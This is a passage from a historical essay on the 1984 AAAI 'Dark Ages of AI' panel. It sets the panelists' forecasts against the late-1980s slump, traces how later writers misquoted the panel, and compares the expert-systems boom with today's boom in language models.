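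| Nobody can get money for anything connected with AI | Federal spending rose until at least 1988. Schwartz's office cut AI and robotics by about a third between 1987 and 1989. | Wrong as stated |
| Researchers hurriedly rename their projects | A DARPA plan of 1989 moved "machine intelligence" under the heading of software. In the 1990s companies sold rule-based programs as "business logic". | Close, but gradual |

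Changes in the rules on patenting algorithms account for some of the rise in patents, so research grew less than the patent counts suggest. Even so, the rise is hard to reconcile with a general loss of interest by industry.

The slump was real and long. No AI researcher won the Turing Award, computing's highest prize, between 1995 and 2010. But Haigh overstates the match with the panel's warning when he writes that by the end of the 1980s "the AI apocalypse was taking place just as described". In August 1989 the Fifth Generation was still running, Strategic Computing still had a budget of around $100 million, and the four software companies in the table were all still in business in some form. McDermott had imagined everyone giving up at once in a backlash. The actual decline was slower and more uneven, and some of it, such as the switch to Sun workstations, was not a backlash.

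### How the panelists' reasoning held up

Ohlander correctly predicted a shakeout among the makers of AI machines and the expert systems companies. He was also right, for about four years, that government funding would grow. He was wrong to put the chance of another retreat by DARPA at "nil". The agency changed its director, its priorities and the head of its computing office within just over three years of the panel.

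His argument about "key successes" worked better for military users than for researchers, since successes in the military did not protect expert systems research from Schwartz. The Pacific Fleet tested an expert system that did in 90 minutes a planning job that took its staff about fifteen hours, and by 1987 the Navy routinely used it to monitor the readiness of its ships. The Army liked its own battle-planning programs enough to help pay for them.

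Roger Schank warned that AI groups inside companies would fail, that this would anger company presidents, and that research budgets would then suffer. There is some evidence that commercial trouble damaged AI's standing in Washington, as he expected, but little support for his account of how it would happen. Roland and Shiman write that the upheaval Schwartz brought to DARPA began outside the agency, above all in the commercial AI world, where Lisp machines were failing and start-ups were not delivering products fast enough for their investors. In their account, the disappointed parties are venture capitalists, and the failing companies are start-ups run by AI experts, the group that worried Schank less. No company president had to persuade Schwartz, who already had a low opinion of expert systems and published it in an encyclopedia article in 1987. The cuts of 1986 also came too early for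 Schank's account to explain them.

John McDermott had argued that people whose expectations were wrong would end up better informed and would not turn away. DEC is a good example, since it learned what its systems could do and what they cost, and kept them. Many other customers learned that they couldn't afford the upkeep. McDermott had nearly equated learning about a technology with continuing to pay for it. His view holds best for companies that had a suitable problem and enough skilled staff, and there were too few such companies to support the industry.

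B. Chandrasekaran came closest to identifying the technical cause. He had mocked the belief that 30,000 rules and faster machines would be enough, and the Strategic Computing plan did aim for expert systems with 30,000 rules. By 1987 Frederick Hayes-Roth, Teknowledge's chief scientist, gave the goal as 10,000 or more. In 1992 Hayes-Roth wrote that the field still lacked a theory of how to organise knowledge so that rule-based systems could grow and remain understandable, which was very close to what Chandrasekaran had said in Austin. In the transcript by McDermott and colleagues, Chandrasekaran also describes a nightmare in which a DARPA bureaucrat stamps "Failure" on one project after another. Schwartz's reviews were fairly close to this, but he was a scientist and shared much of Chandrasekaran's diagnosis.

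His forecast of an "AI dusk" understated the companies' decline but was reasonable for the technology. As he had expected, AI became a small part of larger products. Oracle and other database companies later added rule-based processing to their software, which customers could use without thinking of it as AI.

### Research that grew during the slump

The slump hit expert systems hardest, and other approaches became more common. Judea Pearl of the University of California, Los Angeles, published his main book on Bayesian networks in 1988. A Bayesian network uses probabilities to link possible causes to observations and updates its estimates as new evidence arrives, so it can handle uncertainty in a way that a simple if-then rule cannot. Within a few years, many leading AI researchers had adopted probabilistic methods.

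Neural networks, which learn by adjusting the strength of connections between simple units, had almost disappeared from AI textbooks by the 1980s. In 1986 David Rumelhart, Geoffrey Hinton and Ronald Williams published an influential account of back-propagation, a method for training networks with several layers. Bell Labs used such networks to read handwritten digits, and commercial cheque-processing machines began using its technology in 1996.

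Speech recognition improved throughout the period, partly with DARPA's money. In the 1970s, a group at IBM had stopped trying to write down the rules of language and begun using large collections of text to estimate which words were likely to follow each other. By 1984 its system could transcribe speech with a vocabulary of 5,000 words, although a mainframe computer took all night to process one sentence. Dragon Systems, a small company, used similar methods and had DARPA contracts from 1986. By 1997 it was selling a program for continuous dictation on personal computers. IBM did not class its group's work as AI, so the history of the field's decline leaves out some of the period's most successful research.

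## How the panel has been retold and used in arguments about AI hype

In the best-known account of the Austin panel, Roger Schank and Marvin Minsky correctly predict an AI winter three years before it begins. But Minsky was not on the panel, and Drew McDermott, who described the worst case, thought it unlikely. Writers now cite the panel in arguments about the current AI boom, where a correct prediction would be much stronger evidence than a scenario McDermott doubted.

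### How Minsky got into the story

In the October 2014 version of Wikipedia's *AI winter* article, Schank and Minsky warn the business community that enthusiasm for AI has "spiraled out of control" and that disappointment "would certainly follow". The article describes an AI winter as a chain reaction in which pessimism among researchers spreads to the press, funders make severe cuts, and serious research ends. It cites Daniel Crevier's 1993 history of AI for this account.

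The transcript by McDermott and colleagues contradicts most of these details. Minsky's name comes up once, in Mitchell Waldrop's remarks about Isaac Asimov's seminar. Schank did warn of trouble, but he thought the press was irrelevant and expected the damage to spread through company presidents and the Defense Department. He was not addressing the business community either. He assumed the people left in the room were "the actual AI community", and the man from the Fortune 50 company introduced himself as "probably one of the few business people still here".

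Minsky did speak in Austin, four days before the panel. The programme that Allen posted lists him and Douglas Lenat of Stanford as the teachers of a four-hour introduction to AI on the Monday morning. In *Machinery of the Mind*, Johnson (1984) describes him telling an auditorium of corporate visitors that intelligence was not so mysterious and that machines would one day be conscious. Johnson reports no warning about money, though Minsky could have given one in four hours. The programme's notes for the DARPA session also quote Minsky describing AI as in a "state of chaos" because new companies were drawing away its researchers. Crevier interviewed researchers for his book, so the mistake may have started with somebody who, years later, could easily have combined Minsky's talk to business people with Schank's complaints about business.

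A copy of Wikipedia from February 2024 still credited the prediction to Schank and Minsky. By November 2026 editors had wrongly replaced Minsky with John McDermott and added a footnote citing the transcript. John McDermott, the designer of R1, had spent his whole talk arguing that disappointed sponsors would not walk away. The editors probably confused him with Drew McDermott, whose name is in the footnote. They also softened "would certainly follow" to "could certainly follow", but left a later reference to "Minsky and Schank's prediction" and kept the description of a chain reaction that runs through the press.

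The older version has spread beyond the encyclopedia. *This week in The History of AI*, a post on the website AIWS.net, describes Minsky and Schank as warning of a "second" AI winter. *NLP Meets the World* (Wilson, 2025), a guide for language researchers who talk to journalists, cites Crevier for the statement that Schank and Minsky "referred to" a winter in the 1970s. In the transcript, however, "AI winter" always means a possible future event, and nobody uses it for the 1970s.

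### From a possibility to a prophecy

Other writers name the right speaker but make him sound more certain. In *Why AI is Harder Than We Think*, Mitchell (2021) lists failed promises that self-driving cars would be common by 2020, then quotes Drew McDermott at length. She shortens the passage in ways that change its meaning. McDermott had reported other researchers' worry that "perhaps" expectations were too high, but in her version the worry is his own. She leaves out the words "worst case scenario" and his statement that he didn't think this outcome very likely. She replaces "the strategic computing initiative" with "[funding]", so the failure of one military programme becomes a general collapse. She then adds that a new winter set in about five years later.

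Mitchell believes that McDermott was writing about a cyclical pattern, but he described a single collapse that might happen and did not mention earlier ones. Her main argument, that people keep overestimating AI because they misunderstand intelligence, doesn't depend on this. For one of her four reasons she draws on a better source, McDermott's 1976 essay, which criticised researchers for giving parts of their programs names such as "UNDERSTAND". Such names could mislead other people and the programmers themselves. He suggested calling such a part "G0034" and then seeing whether anyone still believed it understood anything. He may have meant this kind of care when, in Austin, he asked researchers to discipline themselves.

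Thomas Haigh's column in Communications of the ACM includes both the scenario's worst-case label and the word "unlikely", but he overstates how closely events matched the scenario. Part of his evidence for a two-decade slump is that references to artificial intelligence in English-language books peaked in the 1980s, and by 2010 were less than a third as common and still falling.

A History of AI's *Someone Said This Would Happen*, a blog post that was online by April 2026, goes further, calling the match eerie and saying that the future unfolded "almost exactly like that", only in three years instead of five. The post has the same kind of word-count chart as Haigh's column and the same figure of 59 maintainers at DEC, so it probably draws on that column and shouldn't count as a separate judgment. It also wrongly assigns all 59 to XCON.

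The post contains some useful evidence on one item in the worst case, the renaming of projects. Usama Fayyad, who finished a doctorate in AI in 1991, later recalled that no company would hire anyone from the field. Mitchell was advised to leave the term "artificial intelligence" off her job applications when she received her doctorate in 1990. These are two people's memories, but both describe a stigma around the same time.

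The AI researcher Eric Jang (2019) used the transcript differently in *Selected Quotes from "The Dark Ages of AI Panel Discussion"*. He thought much of it read as if someone had written it 35 years later, and he posted 21 quotations that captured how researchers felt and how the public saw AI in 2019. None is from Drew McDermott, so the selection omits his famous scenario. Seven are from Waldrop, mostly about people's fear of losing their jobs or becoming cogs in a machine, and seven are from Schank, mostly about business and the neglect of science. Jang's selection doesn't depend on whether the panel predicted anything, but it shows that the same complaints can accompany very different outcomes. The 1984 boom ended within a few years, while the one Jang was living through grew much larger.

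He also quotes an audience question that retellings usually leave out. The questioner pointed out that some technologies, such as airships, had run into dead ends, while television and the telephone had taken twenty to forty years to get from the laboratory to commercial success, and asked which kind AI was. Schank replied that companies would sell useful "derivatives" of AI and that people shouldn't confuse these with AI itself, but nobody on the panel gave a date.

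### Winters and springs that did not arrive

The panel is famous partly because a downturn followed it. People have forgotten most of the warnings that did not come true, which makes warnings in general look more reliable than they are.

James Hendler, a computer scientist who had managed a research programme at DARPA, gave one of these in 2008. According to Wikipedia's 2014 text, he saw American and European funders moving money from basic research to applications and warned of an AI winter in the 2010s. He reasoned that cuts to basic research do their damage years later, when the supply of new ideas runs out. The 2010s instead brought the largest AI boom yet. Senator traces it to a breakthrough in computer vision in 2012 and to the transformer, the neural network design behind today's language models, in 2017.

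Hendler may have been right that funders were neglecting basic research, but the boom grew out of deep neural networks, which, as Mitchell notes, had existed since the 1970s. They began to solve hard problems once researchers had huge data sets, faster chips and better training methods. A field can advance for a long time using existing ideas, so a cut in basic research is a poor guide to when a winter will come.

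Wilson nevertheless applies Hendler's account of the 1980s to the present. The account lists three conditions for a winter: earlier cuts in government funding, researchers who disown their field's practical successes, and hardware that suddenly becomes cheap. Wilson admits that judging whether these hold now is somewhat subjective. His modest advice is that researchers tell reporters about language technology that works without attracting notice, such as spam filters and searchable archives, and explain how long it took to mature. This is close to what Drew McDermott wanted when he spoke of educating the public, though Wilson doubts that one careful researcher can change how people see the field.

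Garvey (2018), in *Broken Promises & Empty Threats*, wrote that AI booms "have always been followed by busts", and Mitchell wrote in 2021 that the cycle of springs and winters was likely to continue. Neither said when the next bust would come, so nothing that has happened since proves them wrong. Mitchell did list "conversational companions" among the technologies that had proved much harder than expected, and within a few years chatbots were in widespread use.

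Garvey's "always" covers two cases, the boom that ended in the early 1970s and the one that ended in the late 1980s. If Haigh is right that there was no general AI winter in the 1970s, only the second case remains. One or two cases are too few to establish a law.

Optimists have made the same kind of mistake. In 1988 Raj Reddy of Carnegie Mellon, then president of the AAAI, said in his annual address that the "mythical AI winter" might have turned into a spring. DARPA gave up on its self-driving vehicle around that time, and the slump lasted for years afterward. In 1999 Hendler and Devika Subramanian announced in the association's newsletter that "Spring is here!" Their timing was good judged by conference attendance, which reached its lowest point around then, but they were more than ten years early by Haigh's count of words in books.

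### Whether the 1980s are a guide to the present

Senator makes the most detailed comparison between the two booms, in a paper for the AAAI's 2026 conference. He treats expert systems and language models as two ways of storing knowledge. An expert system's hand-written rules were narrow, but a reader could inspect them. Language models cover an enormous range because they learn from internet text, but nobody has checked that text, and it is very hard to see what a model has stored. He argues that in both periods, researchers and companies got excited about the technology before they had carefully worked out what it could do.

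The current AI boom is much larger than the one in the 1980s. Senator counts nine papers with "expert" or "expert system" in the title at the AAAI's 1982 conference. In 2025, 264 had "large language model" or its abbreviation in the title, up from one in 2022. He cites more than $252 billion of corporate investment in AI in 2024, compared with about $1 billion invested in 1985. The two investment figures probably don't measure quite the same thing, and prices roughly tripled in between, but neither difference comes close to explaining the gap.

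His evidence on results is mixed. He cites a survey in which 78% of organisations used AI for at least one function, and a study in which 95% of companies' generative AI pilots were failing. Both can be true, because a company can use a chatbot every day and still fail to build a product with one. A 5% success rate severely tests John McDermott's argument that sponsors would tolerate failures if a reasonable fraction of projects worked, though these figures predate the models of 2026.

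Senator describes three ways in which a boom can end:

- **Disillusionment:** inflated hopes fail, companies close their projects, and research money dries up. He puts expert systems here.
- **Realism:** the boom deflates slowly as people learn what the technology can and can't do, and it becomes one component of larger systems.
- **Explosion:** the technology meets or exceeds expectations and transforms the world, as the internet did.

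He does not rule out an explosion for language models, but he hopes for a responsible middle course and thinks it far more likely than the extremes. He also describes a danger that the Austin panel did not discuss. Competing companies might release systems before they understand the risks and cause a disaster. Governments would then impose heavy regulation, and funding would disappear. This kind of winter could happen because AI was too powerful for its safeguards, even if no one was disappointed by what it could do.

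The internet doesn't fit Senator's scheme well, because internet stocks crashed and the technology still changed the world. Investment, technical progress and research funding can rise and fall separately. In Drew McDermott's worst case all three failed together, and people who cite it often take a fall in one as a sign that the others will follow.

The strongest support for those who expect a bust comes from investment. On 5 November 2026 the Nasdaq Composite, an American share index with many technology companies, fell 5.5%, as The Next Web reported in *AI stocks suffer their biggest sell-off in months...* (2026). Reuters (2026), in *Gathering AI storm clouds doom tech stocks to darkest day in a year*, described investors worried about how companies would finance their AI spending, what it would earn, and whether politics would slow the building of data centres. Shares fell again on 4 December.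 OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, had an adjusted operating loss of $10.9 billion in the third quarter, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI revenue hits $10bn a quarter as its adjusted losses widen* (2026). A company with losses this large needs investors to keep funding it, as the expert systems start-ups did.

By contrast, Benjamin Todd (2026), in *AI wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, scored 18 months of forecasts and found that most people had expected too little. Todd had been more optimistic than most, but even he predicted that models would score only 32% on FrontierMath, a test of very hard mathematics, by the end of 2026. They had reached 94% by September. Skilled forecasters had expected OpenAI and Anthropic to reach a combined $90 billion in annualised revenue by the end of the year, but by Todd's count the companies passed that in July.

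Todd's scores don't establish what will happen next, because federal spending on AI more than doubled in the two years after the Austin panel, and anyone who had scored its pessimists in 1986 would have found them wrong too. Evidence of use is a better reason to doubt the analogy. In 1984 John McDermott struggled to name a second expert system with a record like R1's, whereas OpenAI reported 1.2 billion weekly users in its *DevDay 2026 Recap*. Customers also no longer need to hire knowledge engineers to write and maintain rules, the expense that contributed most to the failure of expert systems. The developer bears most of the cost of training a model, which helps explain how it can have many users and still lose a lot of money.

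The effect of a market fall on AI research would depend on who funds the research. In the late 1980s, civilian agencies made up for DARPA's cuts to basic AI research, at least until 1988. Senator notes that the cost of large models has since helped to draw researchers from universities into companies. A long fall in investment could therefore hurt the most expensive research more directly than the failure of the Lisp machine companies did, even if governments did not cut their grants. University groups that rely on those grants might be affected much less, and could even find it easier to hire.
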